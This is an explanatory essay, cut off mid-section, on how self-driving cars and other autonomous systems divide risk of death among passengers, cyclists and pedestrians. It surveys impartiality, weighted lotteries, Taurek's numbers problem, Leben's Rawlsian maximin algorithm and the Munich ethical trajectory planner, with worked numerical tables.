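# Impartiality in autonomous systems that allocate the risk of harm among several people

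## How an autonomous system divides risk among people

An autonomous system is a machine that changes its behaviour without direct human control, following rules or training that people set in advance. Self-driving cars, some medical robots and automated dispatchers for rescue services are examples. Many of these machines work where people can get hurt, and often no available action makes everyone safer. A dispatcher with one free ambulance and two callers can shorten one caller's wait only by lengthening the other's. A car that gives a cyclist more room leaves less for the vehicle on its other side. The people who program these machines are therefore dividing risk among others, most of whom will never know that anyone made a choice.

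Most of the debate about how autonomous systems should divide risk concerns cars, and for some years it focused on unavoidable crashes. Such crashes are rare, but cars divide risk among people all the time, and this is easiest to see in ordinary driving.

### Lane position, following distance and braking

A self-driving car is in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. *Controlling Vehicle Lateral Lane Positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2014), a Google patent application, describes how software might position the car within its lane. Sensors detect nearby objects and measure their size, speed and position. The software estimates where the car will travel alongside each object and assigns a sideways distance to keep from it. A truck gets more distance than a small car, and motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians get a large distance because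 a collision would hurt them more. The lane may be too narrow to keep every distance, so the software also gives each distance a weight and looks for the best compromise. In this example, the car drives off-centre, closer to the small car.

The small car loses whatever distance the truck gains. Goodall (2016) concluded in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* that, over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and nobody would have agreed to the transfer. Goodall presumes that the purpose is to make any crash less severe. Dolgov and Urmson give a different reason, that trucks tend to wobble, but the driver of the small car faces the same risk either way. The patent application shows that engineers had written down the trade-off by 2014, but it doesn't prove that any car on the road behaves this way.

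A programmer might sensibly have a car leave more distance behind vehicles that do unusually heavy damage in a collision. Goodall points out that a larger share of the remaining crashes would then involve smaller, cheaper cars, whose owners may have lower incomes. This can happen without anyone's risk rising, because the owners of small cars miss out on a safety margin that others receive.

Whether braking to protect one person endangers another can depend on timing. If a car slows early and gently for a pedestrian at the kerb who may step out, the pedestrian is safer, the driver behind has time to react, and the only loss is a few seconds of travel time. If the car brakes late and hard, it protects the pedestrian but raises the chance that the driver behind will run into it. Even slowing early trades travel time for safety. Goodall cites US Department of Transportation values from 2015 of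 $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. By those values, preventing one death is worth about 707,000 hours of delay.

An autonomous car also divides risk among people when it decides whether to overtake a cyclist. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) simulated a car behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. Under the standard settings, the car pulled out to pass, risking a collision with the cyclist or the oncoming vehicles, but it stayed behind the cyclist when controlled by a system trained to count other people's risk.

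Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, ran 683 simulated scenarios of turning, merging and motorway driving. They set the car's planning software to minimise its own risk, the risk to other road users, or the average of the two. In one left turn at a T-junction, the car went first when it minimised only its own risk, but stopped to let another vehicle pass under the other two settings. Across all scenarios, minimising the average instead of only the car's own risk raised the car's risk by about 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Minimising only the others' risk produced the highest total risk, because it increased the car's own risk so much.

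Tolksdorf and colleagues estimate these risks from each road user's own standpoint, including how well that person can predict what the car will do. A car overtaking through someone's blind spot therefore counts as a high risk to that person even if the manoeuvre is objectively safe. The researchers set each road user's uncertainty by hand, and the other vehicles in the simulation did not react to the car. The figures are evidence that a planner can shift risk substantially from one party to another, but they are not estimates of lives saved.

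A car's lane position and braking point affect who bears risk, even if its manufacturer ignores the question. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) points out that planning software distributes risk at least implicitly, and adds that manufacturers have an incentive to favour their own passengers. In its 2020 report *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a European Commission expert group treated this as a matter of public policy, because automated vehicles will not eliminate crashes and someone has to say how the remaining ones should be distributed. The group was willing to see cars give cyclists more space at the expense of less vulnerable road users, provided the total harm to those other users did not increase.

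### Putting numbers on danger

Risk analysts define **risk** as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "risk" can mean a bad event, its cause or its probability, and it is more useful here. Goodall gives the example of a nuclear reactor with a 0.01 per cent chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, which amounts to a risk of one life. When death is the only harm considered, a person's risk is their probability of dying.

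Another Google patent, which Goodall discusses, applies the idea to a car stuck behind a truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give the car a better view but carries some danger. The patent lists possible bad outcomes, assigns each a magnitude and a probability, and multiplies the two to get a penalty. A collision with an oncoming vehicle has magnitude 20,000 and probability 0.01 per cent, so its penalty is 2. Hitting a pedestrian has magnitude 100,000 and probability 0.001 per cent, so its penalty is 1. Losing the camera's current view has magnitude 10 and probability 10 per cent, so its penalty is also 1.

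Goodall stresses that the magnitudes are only examples, but someone had to choose them, and most of the ethical judgment lies in that choice. Hitting a pedestrian counts five times as heavily as being hit by an oncoming vehicle, and interfering with a planned right turn scores 50, more than all the listed dangers combined. Adding the penalties into a single total also hides who faces them, so it no longer matters whether that was the pedestrian or the passenger.

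Keeping that information requires the **distribution of risk**, the list of each affected person's risk under one available option. Adding up the probabilities of death on the list gives the option's **expected deaths**, the average number of deaths per use if the same situation came up many times. The sum is correct even when a single crash could kill several people.

Expected deaths are a natural measure of risk, but not the only one. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, compare a one-half chance that one person dies with a one-third chance that two people die. The first option has fewer expected deaths, 0.5 against about 0.67, but the second has a better chance that nobody dies. They observe that even a utilitarian, who would prefer one death to two, has no automatic answer here, because utilitarianism is compatible with more than one way of evaluating uncertain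 outcomes.

### Trolley cases or risk management

Philosophers writing about self-driving cars often started with the runaway trolley that Philippa Foot described in 1967. The driver can stay on course and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one. In the version for cars, the vehicle can carry on into five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defines a trolley case by four features: exactly two actions are available, the consequences of each are certain, each distributes benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and neither satisfies all the parties.

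Goodall thinks the trolley case is a poor model of driving. Drivers usually have more than two options, including some that split the danger. Trolley cases also leave out uncertainty about both the situation and the outcome. A car's software may estimate a 90 per cent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70 per cent chance that she will run out, and a 98 per cent chance that the blind spot is clear. Rules that ignore probability can also lead to bad decisions. Goodall considers a car with a strict order of priorities, which avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Such a car might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of missing another vehicle when it could have braked and had a minor collision. Goodall proposes risk management instead, in which the system lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by its magnitude,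 and compares the results. The magnitudes remain open to inspection and revision.

Others take this criticism further. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, hold that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known facts. Himmelreich, in *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, argues that extreme situations distract from the hard questions that arise at an ordinary crosswalk. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues from tyre grip and braking dynamics that, given how little the car can know, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. If he is right, this resolves many dilemmas about whether to swerve, but not how to choose a lane position or following distance, which is why Krügel and Uhl deny that "hitting the brakes" avoids the question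 of how to divide risk.

Keeling defends the use of trolley cases while granting, for the sake of argument, that they will never occur. Ideal gases do not exist either, but the ideal gas law helps us understand real ones. Trolley cases are meant to show which features of an action matter morally by holding everything else fixed. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd. A car could ram the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving many, or it could brake. Most people would presumably say braking is permissible. If so, harm cannot be the only thing that counts, and the difference between doing harm and allowing it may count too.

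Keeling addresses uncertainty by separating probabilities from values. In standard decision theory, an agent assigns a probability, *cr(w)*, to each possible state of the world *w*, and a value, *u*, to the outcome of each action in that state. It then chooses the action with the highest sum of *cr(w)* × *u* over all the states. Trolley cases bear on *u*, which must be decided before anyone can calculate expected value, but they do not help with the probabilities. Keeling concedes that answers to trolley cases fail as instructions for a car to follow in a crash, because they assume knowledge the car will not have and a style of explicit rule that engineers mostly do not use.

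Several later writers take similar positions. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, likens trolley cases to laboratory experiments and denies that they are models of real crashes. Paulo (2023), in *The Trolley Problem in the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, goes further and argues that some crash dilemmas are directly analogous to the classic cases. Even Nyholm (2023), who co-wrote the 2016 critique, now finds the comparison useful in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, if only because listing the differences shows what matters.

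Keeling seems right on the narrow point, and Goodall's own argument relies on what is effectively a trolley case. To show that a car should not simply maximise safety, Goodall imagines one that must hit one of two motorcyclists and always picks the one wearing a helmet. But Keeling's division of labour leaves a gap. How chances are spread among people may itself matter morally, and testing whether it does requires examples that involve probabilities, because a case in which everyone's fate is certain cannot show this.

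In practice, the boundary between continuous risk management and a dilemma is blurred. The European expert group doubted that anyone could pinpoint the moment when one turns into the other, so it treated dilemmas as "a limit case of risk management". More recently, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) ranks everyday design decisions about who bears risk above the occasional dilemma.

### Three manoeuvres

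This invented example uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A self-driving car with one passenger is approaching a cyclist and a pedestrian, and it can make manoeuvre A, B or C. Each entry gives a person's chance of death, out of 100,000.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Expected deaths per 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

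A has the fewest expected deaths, and the pedestrian bears nine-tenths of the risk. Switching from A to B lowers the pedestrian's risk from 9 to 5 per 100,000 uses and raises the passenger's and the cyclist's by 3 each, for a net increase of two expected deaths. C treats all three alike, but each of them would be safer under B. The passenger and the cyclist are safest under A, and the pedestrian is safest under B. Which row to choose depends on the decision rule, and the arithmetic alone does not determine which rule to use.

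One can judge a row **ex ante**, by people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, or **ex post**, by what actually happens. The table records ex ante prospects. Although C is perfectly equal ex ante, if there is a crash and only the cyclist dies, the result is just as unequal ex post as it would have been under A. Under any of the three manoeuvres, by far the most likely result is that everybody gets home safely.

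The table also omits much that might matter. Goodall borrows a list of questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, including whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, whether they had any say in it, and whether the decision-maker gains from exposing them. Here the passenger wanted the trip, while the pedestrian may have got nothing from it.

The first question is whether each person's risk should count equally, and whether equal weight is enough to single out a row. The second is how far a system can follow the three people's own preferences about risk, which conflict even in this small example. The third is what impartiality rules out in the algorithms and laws that govern these machines. Impartiality is, roughly, the refusal to let certain facts about who someone is affect the choice.

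## What equal weight requires and what it leaves open

According to the philosopher Bernard Gert's encyclopedia entry *Impartiality* (2005), someone is impartial towards a group in a certain respect if and only if the person's actions in that respect are not influenced by which members gain or lose. Calling a car "impartial" therefore tells us little unless we specify the group and the respect. For example, a car may be impartial among pedestrians when it chooses a path and still favour its passenger over all of them. Gert adds that no impartial method can pick the group, because impartiality presupposes a group. Programmers therefore have to decide on other grounds whether a dog in the road belongs to the group.

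Gert thinks that impartiality is different from treating like cases alike, though many philosophers equate the two. His example is a baseball umpire who feels unappreciated and changes the strike zone every three innings, without caring which team benefits. The umpire's inconsistency makes him bad at his job, but he is still impartial between the teams. A car that swerved left on odd dates and right on even ones would be impartial in the same way.

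Gert also holds that morality demands impartiality when someone breaks a moral rule, such as the rule against killing, but not when someone helps others, since nobody can help everyone impartially. On this view, the demand covers a car that runs people over but not a dispatcher that sends out ambulances. Hooker's *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* gives a better account of the dispatcher. It argues that people may favour friends and family with their own time and money, but officials who hand out resources held in trust for the public must give equal concern to everyone they serve, within limits such as the ban on murder.

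### Why impartiality needs a decision rule

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, apply Gert's definition to unavoidable crashes. Impartiality rules out decisions based on who the potential victims are, but it doesn't determine where the car should go, so the programmer has to add a decision rule. Paulo and colleagues list several that ignore personal characteristics: choose at random, save as many people as possible, stay on course, alternate between the options, or always swerve to the same side.

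Who dies depends on which of these rules the system follows. If a car must hit either one person or three, saving the most people spares the three, while a random choice puts all four at equal risk. With one person on each side, saving the most people doesn't settle which person to spare. The choice of rule also matters when the risks are small, as in the earlier table. A programmer could choose A for its low total risk, B because its most endangered person is safer than under A or C, or C because it distributes risk equally. Gert's test rules out none of these choices.

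Sometimes a programmer needs two rules at once. In another example from Paulo and colleagues, a car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves. Swerving left kills only the child, and swerving right kills only the mother. A rule to save the most people requires the car to swerve but doesn't determine which way. A random choice among all three paths gives each person a two-thirds chance of dying. If the car instead chooses at random between the two swerves, as Paulo and colleagues suggest, each has a one-half chance, which is better for both and leaves neither with grounds for complaint.

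Staying on course is the hardest rule to describe as "equal". Suppose a woman is in the car's path and a man is where the car could swerve. A car that never swerves kills the woman. It would have killed the man if they had swapped places, so their sex had no influence and the choice was impartial. But she had no chance of surviving, and he was never in danger. This is one reason Paulo and colleagues avoid the word "equality", which can also mean equal outcomes or equal chances. The people they surveyed still preferred staying on course to a random choice.

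The woman and the man may have been equally likely to be the one in the road, but the car's rule did nothing to make that so, and often people's chances of being there will differ. If a poor district has no pavements, its residents walk in the road more than other people do, and cars that never swerve will hit them more often, even though nobody aimed at them. The meaning of "course" is also unclear. A motion planner keeps generating paths and picking among them, so someone has to decide whether staying on course means holding the current heading, following the lane or carrying out the last plan.

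### Which differences may count

Impartiality as described so far excludes all personal differences from the choice. Paulo and colleagues contrast this "pure" notion with one that admits morally relevant differences. On the less pure notion, sparing a doctor and killing a criminal might be impartial, because doctors do more for society.

William Godwin took this view in 1793, using an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) discusses at length. A building is on fire, and a rescuer can save either Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid. Godwin would save the archbishop, whose books will benefit thousands of readers, even if the chambermaid were his own wife or mother. This shows no bias towards archbishops, because he counts everyone the decision affects, including the readers. Defenders of such choices often distinguish equal treatment, which here would mean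 leaving both to burn, from treatment as an equal. But it is doubtful that the chambermaid is treated as an equal when she dies for the sake of Fénelon's readers.

Hooker defends the less pure notion more carefully. A manager who rewards the most productive workers pays attention to who benefits, but is still impartial if productivity alone guides the decision. For Hooker, applying a rule impartially means following only the distinctions the rule makes relevant. This standard is easy to meet, since even a car programmed to spare its manufacturer's customers in every crash could apply that rule impartially. Hooker recognises that someone can be partial in choosing rules and still apply them impartially. The example is a man called Stephan, who campaigns for a public code because it favours his own group and then applies it scrupulously to everyone.

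Anyone who defends the less pure notion must therefore list the relevant differences between people and give a reason for each that doesn't depend on who benefits from including it. The usual candidates are fault, physical vulnerability and age.

The pure notion needs no list, but its defenders have to explain why they disregard claims that people really have. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a parent who has promised an heirloom to one son tosses a coin between him and his brother, which is impartial but wrong. Defenders must also say what counts as a personal characteristic. An old person is more likely than a young adult to die in the same collision. If the car may use each person's probability of death, it will treat the two differently; otherwise, it cannot count expected deaths correctly. A programmer who bans age as an input but keeps the probability of death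 still lets age partly affect the car's decisions.

### Four meanings of equal weight

"Weight each person equally" can mean that each death counts the same, that each remaining year of life counts the same, that each person gets the same chance of being spared, or that each person bears the same risk. These four readings can give different answers when the people differ in age. The philosopher Patrick Lin described a car that can swerve left into an eight-year-old girl or right into an 80-year-old woman, and will kill both if it does neither. Suppose, using invented figures, that the girl has a 40 per cent chance of dying if hit and 75 years left to live, while the woman has an 80 per cent chance of dying if hit and 10 years left.

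| What counts equally | What the car does | Girl's risk | Woman's risk | Expected deaths | Expected years of life lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each death | Hits the girl | 40% | 0% | 0.40 | 30 |
| Each year of life | Hits the woman | 0% | 80% | 0.80 | 8 |
| Each person's chance of being spared | Tosses a coin | 20% | 40% | 0.60 | 19 |
| Each person's risk | Hits the girl two times in three | 27% | 27% | 0.53 | 23 |

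A car that minimises expected deaths steers towards the girl, because she is more likely to survive being hit, while one that minimises lost years of life steers towards the woman. A coin toss gives them the same chance of being hit, but the woman's risk of death is twice the girl's because she is frailer. To equalise their risks of death, the car has to hit the girl more often. If both were certain to die when hit, a coin toss would equalise those risks too, and minimising deaths would not decide between them, but minimising lost years would still spare the girl.

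Counting the years each person has left treats every year equally, so it gives the girl's life seven and a half times the weight of the woman's. Life expectancy also varies with sex, health and income, so a car that counted years consistently would have a reason to spare women before men and the rich before the poor, which most supporters of counting years don't want.

A different argument for sparing the young avoids this. Lorente (2020), in *Driven towards a moral crash*, starts from the fact that everyone ages at the same rate. If cars always spare the younger person, everyone's chance of being spared is highest at birth and declines with age in the same way. Lorente calls this equality over a whole life "age-relative equality". The argument doesn't depend on the young having more years ahead of them or on their lives being worth more. Lorente is replying to Lin, who holds that choosing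 by age is the same evil as choosing by race, sex or religion.

Lorente does identify a real difference, since people normally pass through many ages but not through many races. But the profile is equal only for people who live their whole lives under the rule. A woman who is 80 today grew up among cars that gave her no priority as a child, so she would bear the rule's burden in old age without having had its benefit. The rule would also let two years decide between a fifteen-year-old and a seventeen-year-old. Lorente admits that this is uncomfortable but is reluctant to add exceptions, because the car would then need to know more about people. Part of the appeal of using age was that it requires so little private information.

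### Whether the numbers should count

If each death counts the same, two deaths seem worse than one. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that this follows. In his example, a rescuer has a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who each need a fifth. Taurek saw no duty to save the five merely because there are more of them, and suggested tossing a coin.

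This position rests on a view about what a loss is. If five people die, each loses one life, and no one suffers a loss five times as bad as David's death would be for David. Taurek granted that he would save five valuable objects rather than one, but he thought that anyone who reasons about people in the same way forgets that what happens to them matters to them. Tossing the coin shows equal respect because it gives all six people a 50 per cent chance, whereas a policy of saving the five gives David none.

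Taurek also argued from what people may do for themselves. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, sets out this argument with two strangers, X, who could lose a life, and Y, who could lose an arm. If the choice were Y's, Y could permissibly save the arm. Taurek assumes that our duty cannot differ from Y's, so we have no duty to save X. By the same reasoning, David could keep the drug if it were his, so a rescuer may give it to him. Parfit asks whether some difference between us and Y could explain why only we ought to save X. The obvious candidate is that the arm belongs to Y. People may give extra weight to their own interests, and a stranger has none at stake. A car's programmer is normally a stranger to everyone involved, so this argument gives little support to a programmer who wants to ignore numbers, unless the car's job is to act on behalf of its owner.

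Parfit's best-known reply is that we save the larger number because we give equal weight to saving each person: each counts for one, so more count for more. Taurek could accept that each person counts for one. Someone who tosses a coin also disregards who each person is, and would follow the same procedure if David changed places with one of the five. Parfit still needs a reason why an extra person on one side must change the decision. T. M. Scanlon, who shares Taurek's refusal to add up losses across people, offered a reason. He argued that when David faces one other person, their claims balance, but if a second person joins the other side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, the rescuer is treating the newcomer as if she were not there.

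This seems right, but it shows only that the newcomer should make some difference. Raising her side's chance of rescue from a half to two-thirds would do that. **Weighted lotteries** give everyone some chance of rescue and larger groups a better chance. In Frances Kamm's version, each group's chance is proportional to its size, so David would get one-sixth and the five would get five-sixths. On average, 1.67 people would die, compared with 3 under a coin toss and 1 if the rescuer saved the five.

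Hirose (2007), in *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases*, objects that the good to be distributed is being saved, not the chance of being saved, and that giving the single person a chance isn't the only way to show respect. Saunders (2009), in *A Defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, answers both Scanlon and Hirose and concludes that neither refutes the fairness of weighted lotteries. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, rejects the assumption that we must choose between counting lives and tossing a coin, since numbers can matter without obliging anyone to save the larger group every time. John Broome, who has done much to explain why lotteries are fair, thinks a coin toss between one person and five sacrifices too many lives for fairness, because it saves three people on average when the rescuer could have saved five. A weighted lottery saves more people on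 average than a coin toss, but still fewer than five.

### When the groups overlap

In Taurek's example, each person belongs to one group. Cars rarely face such a simple case, because a manoeuvre that hits one person usually spares everyone else, so each person survives under several manoeuvres.

When the groups that could receive a good overlap, it can be impossible to give everyone an equal chance. Hausman (2022), in *Constrained Fairness in Distribution*, considers six people, A to F, and a good that can go to only one of four couples: A and B, A and C, D and E, or D and F. A's chance is the sum of B's and C's, so the three chances can be equal only if each is zero. A lottery that gives the couples equal chances gives A and D one-half each and the other four people one-quarter each. Vong (2020), in *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries*, concludes from such cases that anyone who believes in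 lotteries needs a weighted one.

Vong's lottery gives each of *n* people a share of 1/*n*, then divides each person's share among the groups that include them, in proportion to how many members of each group could also be saved without them. In Jens Timmermann's rival procedure, the rescuer draws a name, commits to saving that person, then draws another name from those who can still be saved as well, and continues until no one else can be added.

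*Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries* (Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka, 2024) compares Timmermann's procedure with Vong's lottery. Suppose 1,000 people are in danger, and a rescuer can save the first 500, the last 500 or any two people. Timmermann's procedure saves only two people 50.05 per cent of the time. Vong finds this deeply implausible and prefers his own lottery, which saves 500 people about two times in three. But if the rescuer can save any three people instead of any two, Vong's lottery saves 500 only about a quarter of the time.

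Such lotteries also cannot always give a larger group a better chance than a smaller one. Tank and colleagues describe six people, of whom a rescuer can save either any three of the first four or the last two. If everyone has equal influence on the draw, the pair gets a one-third chance, while each of the four possible trios gets only one-sixth. Tank and colleagues give up on a pass-or-fail test for lotteries and instead propose scoring each one by the expected number of people saved, divided by the largest number who could be saved together.

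### Scharding's proposal

Scharding (2020), in *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, extends the dispute over numbers to self-driving cars. Suppose a car can go straight and kill four pedestrians, swerve one way and kill a single pedestrian, or swerve the other way and kill its passenger. If *p* is the chance that it goes straight, the expected number of deaths is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*.

| Lottery | Risk to each of the four | Risk to the single pedestrian | Risk to the passenger | Expected deaths |
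|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Chances proportional to the number spared | 1/6 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1.5 |
| Vong's or Timmermann's procedure | 1/15 | 7/15 | 7/15 | 1.2 |
| Coin toss between the two swerves | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Equal chances are possible here because each person dies under exactly one manoeuvre. If the three manoeuvres are equally likely, all six people have a two-thirds chance of surviving, which is what Taurek would want for them. The proportional lottery weights each manoeuvre by the number of people it spares, two for going straight on and five for each swerve, so the chances are in the ratio 2:5:5. In Timmermann's procedure, the car goes straight on only if the first two names drawn are the single pedestrian and the passenger, which has a probability of 2/6 × 1/5, or 1/15. Vong's lottery gives the same figures here. The coin toss between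 the two swerves makes the four safe and gives the other two an even chance of surviving. On the scale that Tank and colleagues propose, equal chances score 0.8, the proportional lottery 0.9, Timmermann's procedure 0.96 and the coin toss 1.

Scharding compares four policies and defends the last: kill fewer people, protect passengers, show equal concern for survival, and recognise everyone's interests. She argues that killing a smaller group to avoid killing a larger one is wrong if the numbers are the only reason, because it disrespects the humanity of the people in the smaller group. Her algorithm will probably kill fewer people, but not because of the numbers alone. The proportional lottery fits this description. Each person has an interest in the manoeuvres they would survive, and every such interest adds equally to a manoeuvre's chance of being chosen. Five times in six, the car kills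 one person rather than four.

Scharding's argument is strongest when there are only two options. Suppose the car must kill either four pedestrians or one. If it simply counts lives, the single pedestrian is certain to die and can fairly say that his life counted only as the smaller number. A proportional lottery gives him a one-fifth chance of surviving but raises expected deaths from 1 to 1.6. Taurek and his critics have long disputed whether giving him that chance justifies the extra expected deaths, and Scharding's appeal to respect is a serious reason on Taurek's side.

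The complaint is much weaker with three options, because a coin toss between the swerves already gives the single pedestrian and the passenger an even chance each. Moving from the coin toss to the proportional lottery lowers the risk to each of them by only one-twelfth and raises the risk to each of the four by one-sixth. One time in six, the car would drive into four people when it could have hit one, and it is hard to see how respect for the other two requires this. Still, the coin toss leaves those two worse off than equal chances for all three options would, raising their risk from one-third to one-half. For the mother and child, limiting the lottery to the manoeuvres with the fewest deaths made both of them safer. Here, the case for that limit has to rest on the benefit to the other four, and Taurek would ask why it matters that there are four of them.

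All four lotteries also treat the choice as one about whom to save. Taurek's rescuer gives out a drug and kills nobody, whereas a car that swerves may kill a pedestrian who was in no danger until it turned. If killing is worse than failing to save, the odds should shift towards going straight on, but none of the lotteries in the table includes such a shift. Each could include one and remain impartial in Gert's sense, because the shift would depend on what the car did to a person and not on who that person is.

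## Rules for distributing risk and the algorithms that apply them

A motion planner normally scores each possible path with a cost function and picks the path with the lowest score instead of drawing lots. To follow a rule about distributing risk, it needs a formula that turns each path's list of individual risks into a score. Three simple formulas lead to three different choices for the car approaching a cyclist and a pedestrian. The risks are again chances of death out of 100,000.

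| Manoeuvre | Passenger, cyclist, pedestrian | Total | Highest | Average difference between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 12 | 5 | 1.33 |
| C | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 6 | 0 |

The total rule minimises expected deaths, so it selects A. Maximin minimises the highest risk that any one person faces, so it selects B, where nobody's risk exceeds 5. The equality rule minimises the differences between people's risks, so it selects C, where everyone's risk is the same.

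The total rule would still select A if the pedestrian bore all 10 units of risk. Maximin would still select B if the passenger and the cyclist also faced 5 units each, even though the total would then be 15. The equality rule would still select C if each person's risk under C were 600 units.

C is hard to defend, because moving from B to C doubles the passenger's risk, raises the cyclist's by half and the pedestrian's by a fifth, and helps nobody. Philosophers call the objection that a rule valuing only equality can favour making people worse off when no one gains the **levelling-down objection**. Such a rule also conflicts with ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects.

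Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several, so C is better than B in one respect but worse overall. Critics doubt that C is better in any respect, since it is better for no one. A programmer doesn't have to settle that dispute, but anyone who accepts the egalitarian reply needs a second rule to balance against equality, and a weight for each. Maximin avoids the objection, because an option that is safer for everyone is also safer for its worst-off person.

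### A Rawlsian algorithm for crashes

Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, proposed maximin as an alternative to minimising deaths. The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. He argued that they would choose to make the worst-off as well off as possible. Leben asked what self-interested people would agree to if they did not know whether they would be the passenger or a pedestrian.

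The car first estimates each person's probability of survival under each action. It then chooses the action whose lowest probability is highest. If actions tie, it sets the tied probabilities aside and compares the next-lowest ones. If every comparison is tied, it chooses among those actions at random.

*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, works through a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes but stays on course, it hits the pedestrians, who each have a 0.05 chance of surviving, while the passenger has a 0.99 chance. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 0.01 chance and each pedestrian has a 0.99 chance. The algorithm chooses the action that gives the worst-off person the better chance of surviving. That chance is 0.05 for braking and 0.01 for swerving, so the car brakes, although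 braking results in 3.81 expected deaths and swerving in 1.03. If each pedestrian had a 0.01 chance of surviving a collision and the passenger had a 0.05 chance, the car would swerve.

The procedure for ties can change which action the car takes. Suppose that anyone the car hits, and the passenger if it swerves, is certain to die. The lowest survival figure is then zero for both actions. If the car sets aside one zero for each action, the next-lowest figure is zero for braking but not for swerving, so it swerves. This version, called leximin, gives the same answer as counting lives when everyone's fate is certain. But if the car discarded every zero at once, no difference would remain and it would choose at random between one death and four. Under leximin, the number of pedestrians decides the choice only when the lowest figures are exactly equal. No car can estimate survival that precisely,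 so errors in the estimates would often determine who gets hit.

Philosophical Disquisitions recounts three objections that Leben considers. The first is that survival may not be all that matters. The car could also count years of life, adjusted for their quality, but it would need everyone's score before deciding, and in the blog post's scenario people have to carry devices that transmit it. The second is that maximin favours whoever is most likely to die, which might discourage people from protecting themselves. The reply is that such crashes are rare and precautions help in all other circumstances. The third is that the car kills more people than it needs to. Leben replies that every rule has counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently, and that maximin may look better to someone who really doesn't know which person they will be.

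*Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Keeling 2017) denies that Rawls's theory supports Leben's algorithm. *On Rawlsian Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Feldhaus 2026) sets out Keeling's argument. Rawls distinguished four stages: choosing principles of justice, writing a constitution, passing laws, and applying those laws to particular cases. The veil of ignorance hides the most information when people choose principles and is gone by the time officials apply laws. Keeling places car crashes at the last stage, where decision-makers should use all the facts. Rawls also recommended maximin only under special conditions, which Keeling thinks crashes do not meet.

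These points show that Leben needs an argument for maximin that does not rely on Rawls's authority, though maximin could still be right for cars. It is also doubtful that programming belongs at the last stage, because a programmer writes a general rule for thousands of future situations, which is more like passing a law than deciding a case. Even so, Rawls would have lawmakers apply principles they had already chosen. Feldhaus suggests that Leben should have started from one of these, the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off.

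Keeling's more damaging objection is that maximin gives too much weight to the worst-off person. A car could save its passenger's life by leaving several pedestrians with severe, lifelong injuries. Death is worse than any of those injuries, so the algorithm protects the passenger no matter how many pedestrians would be injured. According to Feldhaus, Leben answers that such cases are very improbable, and that he would rather be an injured pedestrian than a dead passenger. Feldhaus points out that not everyone shares this preference, since some people who are suffering severely choose to die. The reply also compares the passenger's death with only one injury, although the objection concerns many.

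The appeal to rarity also doesn't help if a planner uses maximin for everyday driving. In an invented example, a car can pass close to a cyclist, who would face a 10 in a million risk of death, or close to a bus stop, where forty people would face a risk of 9 in a million each. Maximin sends the car past the bus stop because the highest individual risk is lower there, but expected deaths rise from 10 to 360 per million passes. Feldhaus recommends what Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit. Someone would have to make those adjustments before the car is released, and the obvious one here is to consider total expected deaths as well.

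### The Munich planner

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich built a planner that combines the total, equality and maximin rules with a discount for responsibility and a limit on acceptable risk. The planner, described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, repeats the whole procedure at every time step.

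The planner first samples many possible paths, each described by progress along the road and sideways position. Geisslinger and colleagues had earlier stressed that, unlike the trolley in the trolley problem, a planner has no default path.

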